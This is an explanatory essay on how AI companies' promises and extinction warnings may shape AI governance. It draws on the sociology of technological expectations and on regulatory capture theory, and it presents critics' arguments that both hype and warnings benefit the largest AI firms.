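# How promises and warnings about AI shape who governs it

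## What are expectations, warnings and regulatory capture?

Public claims about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) affect who funds the technology, who works on it and who writes its rules. Many of the best-known claims come from the companies that build AI systems. Their executives have said that AI will cure diseases and make countries rich, and also that it might kill everyone. Critics argue that both the promises and the warnings serve the largest firms, by attracting customers and researchers or by giving the firms a say over the law. Judging that argument requires some terms from the sociology of technology and the economics of regulation.

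Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, has done most of what the critics find suspicious. In May 2023 he and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In the summer of 2024 Anthropic lobbied California's legislators to amend a safety bill that would have covered its own models. That October Amodei published an essay predicting that AI could produce fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology and medicine in five or ten. These actions don't contradict one another, since a technology can be powerful enough to do great good and great harm, and any company cares about laws it will have to obey. But the same people are describing the danger, selling the product and advising on the laws, and outsiders can check little of what they say.

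### Expectations, hype and catastrophe warnings

Sociologists of technology use "expectation" to mean a public statement about a technology's future that other people act on now. Amodei's forecast about biology is one, since an investor or a health minister who reads it may move money this year because of something that will happen later, if at all. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in Nanotechnology and in Energy*, wrote that scholars were coming to see expectations as central to how science and technology develop. Some expectations are also performative, meaning that they help bring about or change what they describe.

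Hype is an expectation raised beyond what the evidence at the time supports. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. Image-recognition programs had improved enormously by 2016, but nobody had shown one doing a radiologist's whole job. Because the definition depends on the evidence at the time, a forecast can be hype and still come true, and a careful forecast can fail.

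A catastrophe warning is a public claim that AI could cause mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. The May 2023 statement is the clearest example. A warning that a hiring program discriminates against women does not count, however serious the harm. Catastrophe warnings are also expectations, because people act on them, and a warning that goes beyond its evidence is hype in the same sense as an inflated sales pitch.

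The firms at issue are mostly incumbents, meaning firms that already lead a market. Here the word covers the largest AI developers and their main suppliers and investors. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) uses the label "Big AI" for much the same group, including newer companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, and older ones such as Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia. These companies compete with one another and often want different laws, so a benefit to "the incumbents" may go to only some of them.

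### What governing AI includes

Legislatures govern AI by passing statutes such as the European Union's AI Act, and agencies govern it by enforcing them. But statutes usually leave many decisions open. Standards bodies set out the technical details of how to comply. A government institute, an outside auditor or the developer's own staff tests a new model for dangerous abilities, and in most cases the developer decides whether it is fit for release. Governments, foundations and companies decide which research to fund, and therefore which risks are studied.

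Much of this happens inside companies. *A multilevel framework for AI governance* (2023) counts corporate self-governance as a separate layer alongside national policy, but adds that government policy could hold it to account. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, treat auditors and standards bodies as private regulators, which industry can influence much as it influences public ones. A firm can therefore gain authority over AI without any official bending a rule. If only the developer has the computers and access needed to test a model, everyone else relies on the developer's test.

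### Stigler's model and its successors

Regulatory capture is a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. The outcome may be a rule that is too strict or too weak. Many readers are surprised that weak rules count, because the best-known theory of capture deals mainly with strict ones.

The theory of regulatory capture dates from 1971, when the economist George Stigler proposed in *The theory of economic regulation* to treat regulation as something industries acquire. Firms want to use the state's power to coerce, which no company has. Stigler listed four favours they seek: cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, rules that hinder substitutes or help complementary products, and price-fixing. He thought control over entry was usually worth more to an industry than cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who share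 it. By his figures, oil import quotas cost Americans $5 billion a year and were worth no more to the industry than $2.5 billion in cash, but refiners could keep the quotas to themselves. His starkest example of control over entry was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

In Stigler's account, voters put up with this because each of them loses only a little and has little reason to study the matter, while a few firms gain a lot and can reward politicians with money and votes. The equivalent in AI would be a licence that OpenAI or Google could easily get and a start-up could not. According to Wei and colleagues, most people who talk about capture in AI have this model in mind. In *Law Proofing the Future*, for example, Dickinson (2026) cites Stigler in arguing that statutes written specially for new technologies tend to entrench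 the big firms they were supposed to restrain. He would leave most AI harms to the general law of fraud, contract and injury.

Stigler's evidence was thin. He found that American states in the 1930s set looser weight limits on trucks where railway hauls were long, and he inferred that railways had pushed for tight limits only where they competed with trucks on short routes. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay another explanation, that states with long hauls may have had fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. The theory also does not easily explain why regulation begins or ends. An article in ProMarket (2021) concedes that industries have opposed new regulation too often to ignore, and Carrigan and Coglianese add that Congress and the agencies freed airlines and trucking from entry controls within about a decade of Stigler's essay.

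Later writers therefore widened the model. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get weaker rules or enforcement than the public interest calls for. They think most of the alarm about capture in recent decades has been about this kind. One tool of corrosive capture is preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws on the same matter. In the 1990s and early 2000s, for example, two federal banking agencies declared that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks they supervised.

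Industry can also influence regulators without money. Kwak (2014) argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* that regulators can come to see the world as the industry does because they move in the same circles, admire its leading figures or depend on it for information. They may sincerely think they are serving the public. AI regulation looks exposed to this influence because developers know far more about their systems than officials do and their executives have high standing. A related channel is agenda-setting, or influence over which problems and remedies policymakers consider. An official who has spent a year discussing one danger with AI companies may never ask whether another mattered more.

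### How to tell capture from influence

Wei and colleagues call something regulatory capture only when a policy outcome goes against the public interest and industry influence produced that outcome through an identifiable channel.

Industry influence alone doesn't establish regulatory capture, because companies sometimes give good advice. They know how their models work, and a regulator who refused to meet them would write worse rules. If a firm lobbies for a sensible safety requirement and gets it, the public has lost nothing. A bad policy isn't enough either, because legislators can make mistakes without industry influence. They may be in a hurry, misunderstand the technology, or answer to some other group.

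The causal half of the test is harder to satisfy than most accusers seem to realise. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president, advising him not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated the railways, because it would in time adopt the railways' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one man with a stake in the matter predicted capture. Similarly, a leaked memorandum from an AI company could establish what the company hoped for, but someone would still have to show that officials did it and that they did it because of the company.

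Regulatory capture can be hard to prove even when events are well documented. In 1992 Barbara Smiley, a Californian, sued Citibank, claiming that its credit-card late fees broke state law. During the case, the bank's federal regulator proposed a rule classing late fees as interest, which left Citibank subject only to the law of South Dakota, where it had based its credit-card business. The Supreme Court deferred to the regulator, and Citibank won. Kwak, who recounts the case and has little sympathy for the banks, still hesitates to call it capture. One could argue that sparing banks fifty sets of state limits would make credit cheaper for everyone, and the agency might have reached its reading of the statute on its own. A financial crisis followed years of such decisions, but Kwak argues that policies are gambles, so a terrible result does not by itself show that a policy was bad when officials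 chose it.

The other half of the test, the public interest, is even harder to apply. In 17 interviews with Wei and colleagues, experts named 14 different goals for AI regulation, including preventing harm, innovation, competitiveness and privacy. Someone who puts innovation first will see a strict licensing law as incumbents shutting out rivals, while someone who puts preventing harm first will see the lack of one as incumbents escaping control. Both can point to real lobbying. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests taking the public interest from the statutes that Congress has passed and asking whether an agency has drifted from them towards the industry. That works tolerably well for drugs or banks, but it helps much less with AI while legislators are still writing the statutes, because the companies may be influencing the standard by which capture would be judged.

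Readers can disagree even about which tactics are present in a text. When Birhane and colleagues searched 100 news articles for tactics that enable capture, two people read each article separately. They identified exactly the same tactics in 21 articles and had none in common in 35, and they reached agreement only through discussion. These signs of influence, such as lobbying or misleading claims, are easier to spot than harm to the public interest. For cultural capture, the difficulty may be permanent. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, Kwak (2016) "completely" concedes that he cannot isolate its effect, since every regulatory decision has several sufficient causes.

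Capture does still happen, but Carpenter and Moss think that it is usually partial, and that a partly captured rule often leaves the public better off than no rule would. If so, a finding that AI firms had shaped a safety law in their favour would be a reason to repair the law, and to repeal it only in extreme cases.

### Truth, sincerity and benefit

When an AI executive makes a large claim, listeners tend to ask three questions at once: whether it is true, whether the executive believes it, and who gains from it. Each question needs different evidence. Tests of AI systems and the record of past forecasts can help show whether the claim is true. Private correspondence and a willingness to lose money over a stated belief can help show whether the executive is sincere. Researchers can find out who benefits by examining contracts, appointments and the wording of laws, without settling whether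 AI threatens humanity.

The history of drug safety shows that rules can favour large companies even when the danger they address is real. In the late 1950s and early 1960s, the sedative thalidomide caused birth defects and deaths among thousands of children, and governments responded by demanding much more testing before a drug goes on sale. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's view that large, established drug companies bear the high cost of this testing far better than small innovators do. He says the American banking reforms of 2010 similarly drove out many smaller banks. The drug rules may well have been worth having even though big companies gained on small ones, and it would have been badly wrong to infer from that gain that the danger was invented.

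People make that inference about AI when they dismiss talk of extinction because it flatters the firms that build the systems. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake of deciding that a warning is true and then accepting whatever remedy the person who gave it favors. Accusations of capture should be judged the same way as the claims they are used against. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some accusations from companies and investors who would profit from lighter rules, but that interest does not make the accusations false.

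Whether influence counts as capture can also depend on sincerity. Carpenter and Moss find capture only where an industry knowingly pushes policy away from the public interest. Wei and colleagues require only that the industry's influence had that effect, which is a more workable test for AI because it is hard to learn what executives privately believe. Suppose the head of an AI company sincerely believes that only firms like hers can manage such a dangerous technology, and persuades a government to leave the job to them. Wei and colleagues would call that capture if the public ended up worse off, but Carpenter and Moss would not.

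## How do promises about a technology win money and authority?

Long before a company can influence a law, it needs money, allies and a reputation for knowing where a technology is heading. It seldom has much of a product at that stage, so it asks investors, officials and customers to act on what it says about the future. Sociologists have studied these requests closely since the 1990s. Van Lente (1993), in *Promising technology*, traced expectations in a research project at the chemical company Akzo, the rise of membrane technology and the worldwide race to build high-definition television. In all three cases, he found people turning promises into requirements.

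### From promise to requirement

In Van Lente's promise-requirement cycle, a promise that others accept becomes a demand that its makers and funders have to meet. British research on xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, went through the whole cycle in the 1990s. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) asked people involved in it to look back on their earlier expectations, and *Hope Against Hype* (Brown, 2003) drew on the same research.

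The cycle starts with a promise, usually a vague one. For example, biologists had learned to give pig tissue some of the genetic markers of the human immune system, and they suggested that patients' bodies would then tolerate pig organs. If that worked, hospitals would never have to run short of organs again.

Next, allies and funders accept the promise, often for reasons of their own. Kidney patients' associations pushed hard for the research. The drug company Novartis financed Imutran, a British firm in the field. One researcher told Brown and Michael that drug companies saw a huge market for the immune-suppressing drugs that recipients would need.

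The promise then influences the agendas of people who are not developing the technology. The popular promise of xenotransplantation was about whole organs, so the British body that regulated it included a transplant surgeon but no neurologist, even though researchers also hoped to use animal cells to treat Parkinson's disease.

Acceptance of a promise creates what sociologists call a protected space, in which a project gets money, permission and time before it can show results. Researchers had money from Novartis and permission for primate experiments that ranked among the most severe British law allowed. The justification was the expected benefit to patients, which one member of the regulatory body thought people grossly overestimated.

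Finally, the promise becomes a requirement, because people who have paid want a specific result by a certain date. One British company had expected to start trials on patients in 1996, but researchers first had to prevent hyperacute rejection, in which the body destroys a foreign organ almost at once. A team that meets such a requirement can make a more exact promise and ask for more support. Borup and Konrad say that repeating this process may narrow the gap between the promise and the work, though it doesn't always do so.

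The cycle worked unusually well for microchips. In the 1960s the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that chips would keep growing more complex at a steady rate. Chip makers believed him and paid for the research that would keep the prediction true. In *The business of expectations*, Pollock and Williams (2010) quote Van Lente, who calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but they dislike the phrase because it suggests that any forecast would come true if enough trusted people repeated it. Moore's prediction also depended on engineers finding ways to make smaller transistors.

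### Where the cycle breaks

Transplant researchers expected the rest to be easy once they had dealt with hyperacute rejection, but they ran into further immune reactions. A protected space makes these problems hard to see from outside. In Brown's account, which follows Van Lente, advocates have to sound more confident as doubts grow, or their allies might leave. When advocates can't keep this up, support collapses all at once. Novartis withdrew its money from Imutran, an early promoter of the technology, almost overnight and before Imutran had a treatment to sell, just as reports leaked about the concealment of negative findings.

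A promise can also fail earlier, when a rival attracts the same allies. By the time of the interviews, the chair of a British kidney patients' organisation said patients thought stem cell research had overtaken pig organs. Or it can fail later, when buyers refuse the product, as many European shoppers did with genetically modified food. A failed promise can return. *The role of overpromising in system change* compares the enthusiasm for a hydrogen economy in the 1970s with another wave around 2000. Both times, people committed to overly optimistic hopes that suited the mood of the period.

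Brown and Michael think promoters often escape the consequences of failure. An entrepreneur can profit from a rising share price years before anyone knows whether the technology works and then move to another field, while investors, patients and public bodies bear the loss. Mads Borup and colleagues were more hopeful in 2006, arguing that people who make a promise become answerable for it. Pollock and Williams reply that this depends on the promise. People are unlikely to be held to a distant forecast hedged with technical uncertainties, but they risk embarrassment if they make a forecast for next year. Amodei's forecast about medicine is the safer kind, because the five or ten years he gives start only once sufficiently powerful AI exists.

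### Who believes a promise

Nearly everyone Brown and Michael interviewed said that early hopes for xenotransplantation had been unwise and had given way to obstacles. They disagreed about whether the same would happen with stem cells, which were then attracting similar excitement. A kidney surgeon who had worked on the immunology of animal transplants expected stem cells to advance quickly. He thought pig kidneys had failed because putting them into people went against basic biology. A biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute, famous for its work on cloning, expected stem cells to meet the same obstacles. He thought scientists in every new field exaggerated because they needed money.

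Each man was using an old failure to argue about where support should go next. Brown and Michael point out that recalling past failures itself affects a new field's prospects, since a sceptic who says that people have heard it all before makes it harder for the field to find allies. The field may deserve those allies. The surgeon's argument from nature has also weakened with time. In March 2024, surgeons in Boston transplanted a gene-edited pig kidney into a living patient.

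Brown and Michael explain these differences using the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's idea of the certainty trough, which relates people's uncertainty about a piece of knowledge to their distance from the work that produced it. Scientists who run the experiments are quite uncertain because they have seen how much can go wrong. Opponents and competitors also doubt the work, sometimes on moral or political grounds. The people in between, who use the knowledge or have committed themselves to it without producing it, are the least uncertain.

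If that is right, the investors and officials who hand out money will often be surer of a technology than the people building it. But Brown and Michael observe that a researcher who is cautious in the laboratory may speak with great certainty when raising funds, and the heads of AI companies do both jobs. The evidence for the trough here is a small set of interviews, and it doesn't fit perfectly, since the surgeon had seen one technology disappoint at close range and was still optimistic about the next.

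### Promising as a way of running research

In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, Joly argues that promising has become a regime, or a stable set of rules and habits, for deciding what to research in biotechnology, nanotechnology and similar fields. People who make these promises claim to have the solution to a problem their audience faces, which also lets them define the problem. For example, promoters of genetically modified crops presented them as the answer to world hunger, so opponents who blamed hunger on poverty and politics had to debate the crops instead of those causes.

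Promoters add urgency by warning that a country that hesitates will fall behind for good. They may also present the future as a law of nature. People treat Moore's law this way, although it depends on what companies decide to spend. Later the choice of technology becomes hard to reverse. Joly thinks agricultural research became so committed to genetically modified plants that it shut out ecological methods of farming. He admits that nobody can prove whether those methods would have been better or worse.

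Joly's strongest complaint is that under this regime the public is supposed to wait while promoters develop the technology, then become satisfied customers. Those who object look ignorant or cruel. In France, people accused opponents of genetically modified crops of denying treatment to children with cystic fibrosis, because one experimental maize plant produced an enzyme for treating the disease. It later turned out that the enzyme could come from other sources. Joly also worries that officials who promote a technology while responsible for protecting the public from it can't easily change sides when concerns arise.

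He also notices that promoters tell investors and patent offices that a technology is radically new, but tell worried citizens that it is only a small extension of something familiar.

Joly calls his account a first attempt and supports it with examples rather than systematic comparison. He proposes an alternative, "collective experimentation", in which people who have a problem help develop the solution, as programmers do with open-source software. This process is slow, and many participants will wait for others to take the risks. Joly and Le Renard (2021) returned to the proposal with four case studies from genetics and nuclear energy.

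### Companies that sell forecasts

Some firms make money by judging other people's promises. Pollock and Williams studied Gartner, the largest of the "industry analysts" that advise companies on information technology. They call such firms "promissory organisations", which produce forecasts in bulk and influence the markets they describe. A company choosing software can't test every product, so it relies on an analyst's categories and criteria, and suppliers have to take notice of them. Analysts often criticise suppliers, but they too gain authority from uncertainty about the future.

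Gartner's best-known product, the hype cycle, is a chart that shows interest in a technology rising to a peak, sinking into disillusionment and then recovering as the technology proves useful. The sociologist Arie Rip called the chart a folk theory, widely repeated and never systematically tested. Joly objects that it makes disappointment look natural, so nobody has to answer for the original promise. Pollock and Williams are less dismissive of analysts. They say the label "folk theory" draws attention to how widely an idea has spread and away from the work of producing it.

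They also want sociologists to say how much a forecast influenced events, and they borrow a scale that MacKenzie devised for economic theories. Using a theory may have no visible effect, or it may make some difference, sometimes making the world more like the theory and sometimes less. A forecast of a bank's collapse can cause the collapse by starting a run. But a catastrophe warning that people heed may prevent the disaster it describes, and afterwards it will look like hype.

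### High-definition television

Japanese engineers led the development of high-definition television. *Is Seeing Believing?* describes an experimental programme in Japan and the carefully staged demonstrations that promoters used in the 1970s and 1980s to try to establish technical standards. Governments saw more promise in the technology than a much sharper picture for viewers. Crane wrote that the right choice of system could open markets for American industry and secure the country's technological base, and that the wrong one might damage the economy and national security. *HDTV* (Alvarez, Chen and colleagues, 1999) calls the American effort a race that the government started.

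Japan's early promoters lost that race. Their system was analogue, and so was the rival system that European governments and manufacturers backed. American engineers overtook both with digital compression. Europe gave up its system in 1993. That year the competing American teams combined their designs in a "Grand Alliance", and the federal regulator adopted a digital standard in 1996.

The clearest winners were American television stations. In 1987 they used the prospect of high-definition broadcasting to resist handing unused television frequencies to mobile radio. In 1996 Congress restricted the new digital licences to existing stations, which paid nothing for them. Mobile radio users, who had wanted the frequencies, had to wait, and viewers paid for new sets or converter boxes but had little say in the standard. High-definition television is now ordinary, so the promise was broadly correct,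 but it also helped existing stations keep a valuable public resource.

### Pharmacogenomics

Pharmacogenomics, or pharmacogenetics, is the study of how genes affect people's responses to drugs. Its promoters promised medicines matched to the patient. Hedgecoe and Martin, in *The Drugs Don't Work*, observed that most of the debate was highly speculative, since little or no working technology was yet on the market. They described two visions of the field. In one, a company might use genetic tests to develop new drugs for particular groups. In the other, a doctor might use them to avoid giving an existing drug to someone it would harm. The choice between these visions had commercial consequences, and Joly cites them as an example of how visions can direct a young technology.

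In December 2003 a British newspaper reported that Allen Roses, GlaxoSmithKline's vice-president of genetics, had admitted that the company's drugs did not work on most patients. Hedgecoe opens *The Politics of Personalised Medicine* with this "most peculiar" headline. The remedy for the problem Roses described lay in his own field. A researcher at Roslin told Brown and Michael that the drug industry was spending "a gigantic fortune" on pharmacogenomics, and that nobody yet knew whether it was useful.

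Ordinary investors could lose heavily by investing in such hopes. Icelanders heard that the company deCODE would use the nation's genetic data to develop drugs, and that they would get privileged access to the treatments and a share of the profits. With their government's encouragement, many put their savings into the company. According to Brown, its shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value after it was listed on the stock market.

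People other than specialists helped shape the reputation of pharmacogenetics. In *Pharmacogenetics as Alien Science*, Hedgecoe traced the reception of a 1995 finding that people with a gene variant called APOE4 responded less well to tacrine, a drug for Alzheimer's disease. Most experts on the disease attached little importance to the finding, but review articles kept citing it, which helped create expectations of personalised medicine. The certainty trough would predict this, since it holds that people who produce knowledge are often less certain of it than people who use it. Ethicists may also have raised expectations, according to *Bioethics and the reinforcement of socio-technical expectations*, because asking how to share a new treatment fairly usually assumes that the treatment will exist.

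The results were real but narrower than promised. *Pharmacogenetics*, an editorial in the BMJ in 2004, could name only a few apparent successes, such as the breast cancer drug Herceptin and the HIV drug abacavir. Both have lasted, and doctors now routinely test patients for a gene variant before prescribing abacavir, because carriers risk a dangerous allergic reaction. Doctors still prescribe most common drugs without a genetic test.

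### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is the manipulation of matter at the scale of billionths of a metre. In December 2004 a senior official in the US Department of Commerce told a conference that nanotechnology might feed the hungry, clean up pollution, eradicate diseases and enable the blind to see. He said that trying to halt it would therefore be unethical. Joly quotes the speech as an example of promoters turning a promise into a moral duty.

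The word "nanotechnology" itself attracted money. Borup and Konrad describe it as an umbrella term for existing work in physics, chemistry and biochemistry. A chemist could continue much the same research and apply for funds from a new programme, although some scientists found that the label restricted them. The American government launched a national initiative in 2000 and has since spent more than $40 billion on it.

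The engineer Eric Drexler did the most to popularise nanotechnology but gained little from it. His 1986 book promised machines that would build objects atom by atom, and warned that self-copying ones might consume the living world, a scenario known as "grey goo". Established scientists adopted the word "nanotechnology" but rejected his machines. The chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate and a leading advocate of the federal nanotechnology programme, argued publicly that they could not work. The money went mainly to conventional chemistry, materials science and electronics. Drexler's case shows that people who warn of a danger do not always end up in charge of it.

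Nanotechnology has produced better coatings, electronics and ways of delivering drugs, including the fatty particles that carry the genetic material in some Covid-19 vaccines, but it has not ended hunger or disease. It is hard to say how much credit the programme deserves, because the term "nanotechnology" also covers work that would have gone ahead without the programme. Van Lente, Coenen and colleagues note in *Expansions of Nanotechnology* that the grand visions still captivate some audiences, while others still contest them.

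Governments paid for research into the ethics and social effects of nanotechnology, partly because they remembered the fight over genetically modified crops. Joly thinks they still treated citizens as outsiders whose irrational fears needed monitoring. He also blames escalating claims about the technology for drawing debate to grey goo and human enhancement. These topics had little to do with what laboratories were doing, and they crowded out more relevant questions.

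### Earlier booms in artificial intelligence

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took almost forty. Historians of AI usually say such disappointments led to "AI winters", periods in the mid-1970s and early 1990s when funders lost patience.

Galanos (2023), in *Expectations and Expertise in Artificial Intelligence*, doubts that AI has alternated between summers and winters. He examined documents from the booms of 1960 to 1975 and 1980 to 1990, and interviewed 25 British specialists, mainly between 2017 and 2019. He argues that AI is a bundle of techniques, and that people kept improving many of them during the supposed winters. Excitement moved from one social group to another, or returned under a new name. Funders also changed what they paid for. Many researchers wanted to build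 machines that thought like people, but investors and governments wanted industrial and military tools, and AI gradually narrowed to building those tools.

Galanos's interviewees disliked hype because it led people to hope for, or fear, more than the specialists could deliver. Many also admitted to exaggerating slightly when they applied for money. People rarely volunteer this about themselves, so the admissions are useful evidence, but 25 specialists in one country can't show how common the habit is. Galanos also found that famous people without technical training had done much to shape public debate, with visions of both utopia and human extinction. He thought governments had come to see AI as a narrow technical field, but that judgement was soon out of date. In May 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said she expected AI to approach human reasoning the following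 year.

### ChatGPT

*Ask Me Anything* (Bareis, 2026) is the most detailed study of the excitement that followed ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Bareis examined the websites of six chatbots, public statements by 17 prominent technology figures and 86 New York Times articles, covering the period to August 2024. He looked for recurring metaphors, stories and theatrical devices, and identified four elements of the hype.

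The companies presented chatbots as sources of knowledge. ChatGPT's page carried the invitation "Ask me anything", although the program often made up its answers. Journalists then focused on chatbots' uncanny behavior, most famously when Microsoft's chatbot urged a New York Times reporter to leave his wife. The press also described a battle among technology giants. Bareis found that the newspaper used the battle image more than the companies' chief executives did, and Google's Sundar Pichai said that talk of a race sometimes worried him. Claims of salvation and apocalypse came last, including the 2023 statement on extinction, which von der Leyen repeated in a speech that September.

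Bareis concludes that the episode gave a few powerful people the authority to describe society's future. His material shows who got to speak and how newspapers amplified them, but it is weaker evidence of their motives. He defines hype as exaggerated, implausible and opportunistic, so calling the speakers opportunists partly repeats his definition. He also says they don't care whether their claims are true, which nobody can learn from websites and interviews. His list includes both Sam Altman of OpenAI, who had a product to sell, and Yoshua Bengio, an academic scientist without one. Bareis acknowledges that he did not study investment, so he can't say how much money the excitement attracted.

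ChatGPT also differed from pig organs because anyone with a browser could try it. It had about 100 million users within two months or so, and many kept using it because it helped with their work. Bareis treats the chatbots' mistakes in logic as a natural result of a design that only predicts sequences of words. Language models have since proved mathematical theorems that people had long failed to prove. "Ask me anything" was hype in 2022, but some of the speakers he criticises judged the direction of the technology better than he did.

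### Limits of the approach

Most of these studies concern technologies that were already famous for their promises. Sociologists have paid much less attention to projects that asked for money modestly, some of which must have succeeded. To measure what a bold promise adds, a researcher would have to compare similar projects that made large and small claims, and none of the studies above does that. Brown and Michael also acknowledge that people who look back on a failure tend to revise their account of what they once believed, and their own evidence consists largely of such recollections.

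Influence is hard to establish from texts. Von der Leyen's speech proves that the extinction statement had reached the top of the European Commission. But the Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement, so the speech alone can't show that the warning changed the law.

The research also deals mainly with positive expectations, which Borup and Konrad thought outweighed negative ones in most fields of science and technology. The standard cases reflect this, so sociologists know much more about how promises attract investors than about how warnings do.

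A promise can be performative without being false. DeepMind, now part of Google, was founded in 2010 with the aim of "solving intelligence", and it attracted money and leading researchers with little evidence that it could. It used the money to develop AlphaFold, a system that partly fulfilled the promise. In 2020 AlphaFold predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments, a goal biologists had pursued for fifty years.

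## How could both hype and warnings serve the largest AI firms?

The heads of AI companies talk about both the benefits and the dangers of their technology, whereas people who promoted pig organs or high-definition television left the dangers to their opponents. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the one-sentence statement on extinction that Dario Amodei signed, along with Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025) lists three more Anthropic leaders among the signatories: the president, Daniela Amodei, and the co-founders Jared Kaplan and Chris Olah. Many other signatories were academics, including Bengio, and Hinton signed after leaving Google. In the statement, the signatories called for the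 risk to be treated as "a global priority", but they proposed no law and blamed nobody.

Companies rarely warn the public that their product might kill everyone, as AI firms have. Cigarette makers, for instance, spent decades asking for more research into whether smoking was harmful. Critics have therefore asked what AI firms gain from these warnings. They give six answers, which need different evidence and sometimes contradict one another.

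### Six versions of the argument

In the exemption version of the argument, a firm can persuade officials to leave it alone by promising growth and national advantage, because governments want growth and are afraid of falling behind other countries. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, made this case in 2025 about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. Firms keep forecasting that AGI will arrive soon, which in the institute's view "gives governments an excuse to sit on their hands". Rules look pointless if another company will build AGI whenever one holds back. Even the pollution from data centres can seem acceptable if AI is expected to help solve climate change. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has argued that AI has a better chance of solving it than people, who are not set up to coordinate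 against it.

The institute also thought the forecasts had little basis, citing a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers, 76% of whom doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. That scepticism is much less convincing now, given what language models have since done in mathematics. But the exemption version of the argument doesn't depend on the promise being false, because a government can wrongly waive the rules for a technology that works.

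One argument is that warnings about AI's dangers help sell it, because buyers and investors want powerful software and a program that could end civilisation must be powerful. The technology writer Karl Bode made this argument in *Selling You The End Of The World* in 2026, after news reports that Anthropic wanted a pause in AI development. He called the coverage "a lot of free marketing" and pointed out that Anthropic hadn't really committed to pausing.

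Critics can supply this advertising too. In 2021 the historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that is "parasitic upon and even inflates hype". Belshaw quotes the passage in *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* and takes an example from the writer Cory Doctorow, who mocks the idea that Meta owns a "mind-control ray" for making people buy things. A critic who warns that Meta can control minds repeats what Meta would like advertisers and investors to believe. Vinsel's idea explains how an honest warning from an outsider could help a firm, but it makes the claim that warnings help sell AI harder to test, since almost any mention of AI might count as publicity.

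In the distraction version of the argument, officials and journalists who spend their limited time on extinction have less for discrimination, fraud or deepfakes, which firms could be made to pay for now. Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) that executives made current risks "seem much smaller" by drawing attention to future ones. He notes that neither an American government document from 2016 nor a European Commission one from 2021 listed societal collapse among the risks of AI. When von der Leyen repeated the extinction statement in September 2023, she also praised the voluntary rules that American companies had designed. Kayser-Bril says she pushed a few months later to weaken much of the AI Act.

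The order of events can't show that the warning caused a retreat. Legislators passed the act in 2024 with its rules on hiring software still in it. Kayser-Bril also describes the extinction statement as the work of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, but a non-profit organised it and many academics signed it.

His colleagues Müller and Spielkamp make a more careful argument in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*. They observe that a warning about superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any person, costs a company nothing in the short run. Either people keep control of the technology and the profits continue, or they lose control and profits no longer matter. This is true of the warning alone, but a remedy such as a compulsory delay before release could cost a company a great deal.

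One argument is that promises and warnings both draw researchers, donors and critics into work that depends on the firms. *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI* (Vertesi, boyd and colleagues, 2026) describes topics such as AI safety as "decoys" that keep critics busy with technical details while a small group of companies and financiers gains power. It says these decoys also "enroll" outsiders in the industry's project. In 2023, for example, academics and charities had to present their work as advancing or criticising AI because funders had moved their money to that field.

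People worried about extinction make a similar complaint. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, blames researchers who cared about safety for scaling up OpenAI's GPT models and then founding a "safety-first" rival that competed on capabilities. Its author admits it is not a balanced analysis.

In the authority version of the argument, the more frightening and technical a danger seems, the more officials depend on the people who built the system. Kayser-Bril thinks executives wanted to argue that "only they, the makers of the systems," could control them. Vertesi and colleagues make much the same point about warnings of extinction. The AI Now Institute adds that talk of AGI displaces other kinds of expertise, such as a nurse's knowledge of how software affects patients.

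The French developer Mistral, a competitor, has made the same complaint. In July 2026 it told Axios that a handful of companies deciding "behind closed doors" what was safe for everyone was itself a risk (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Anthropic's account of its purpose comes fairly close to what these critics describe. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes the company calling its work "a calculated bet" that, if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers focused on safety should be at the front. That is an argument for those developers to build the technology, but it doesn't follow that they should also regulate it.

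The entry-barrier version is closest to Stigler's theory. In it, warnings lead to rules that cost money to follow, which large firms can afford more easily than small ones. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in July 2023 that "big companies basically want a government-protected cartel," according to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the ‘big companies’* (Confino, 2023). He thought their lobbying was also aimed at open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify.

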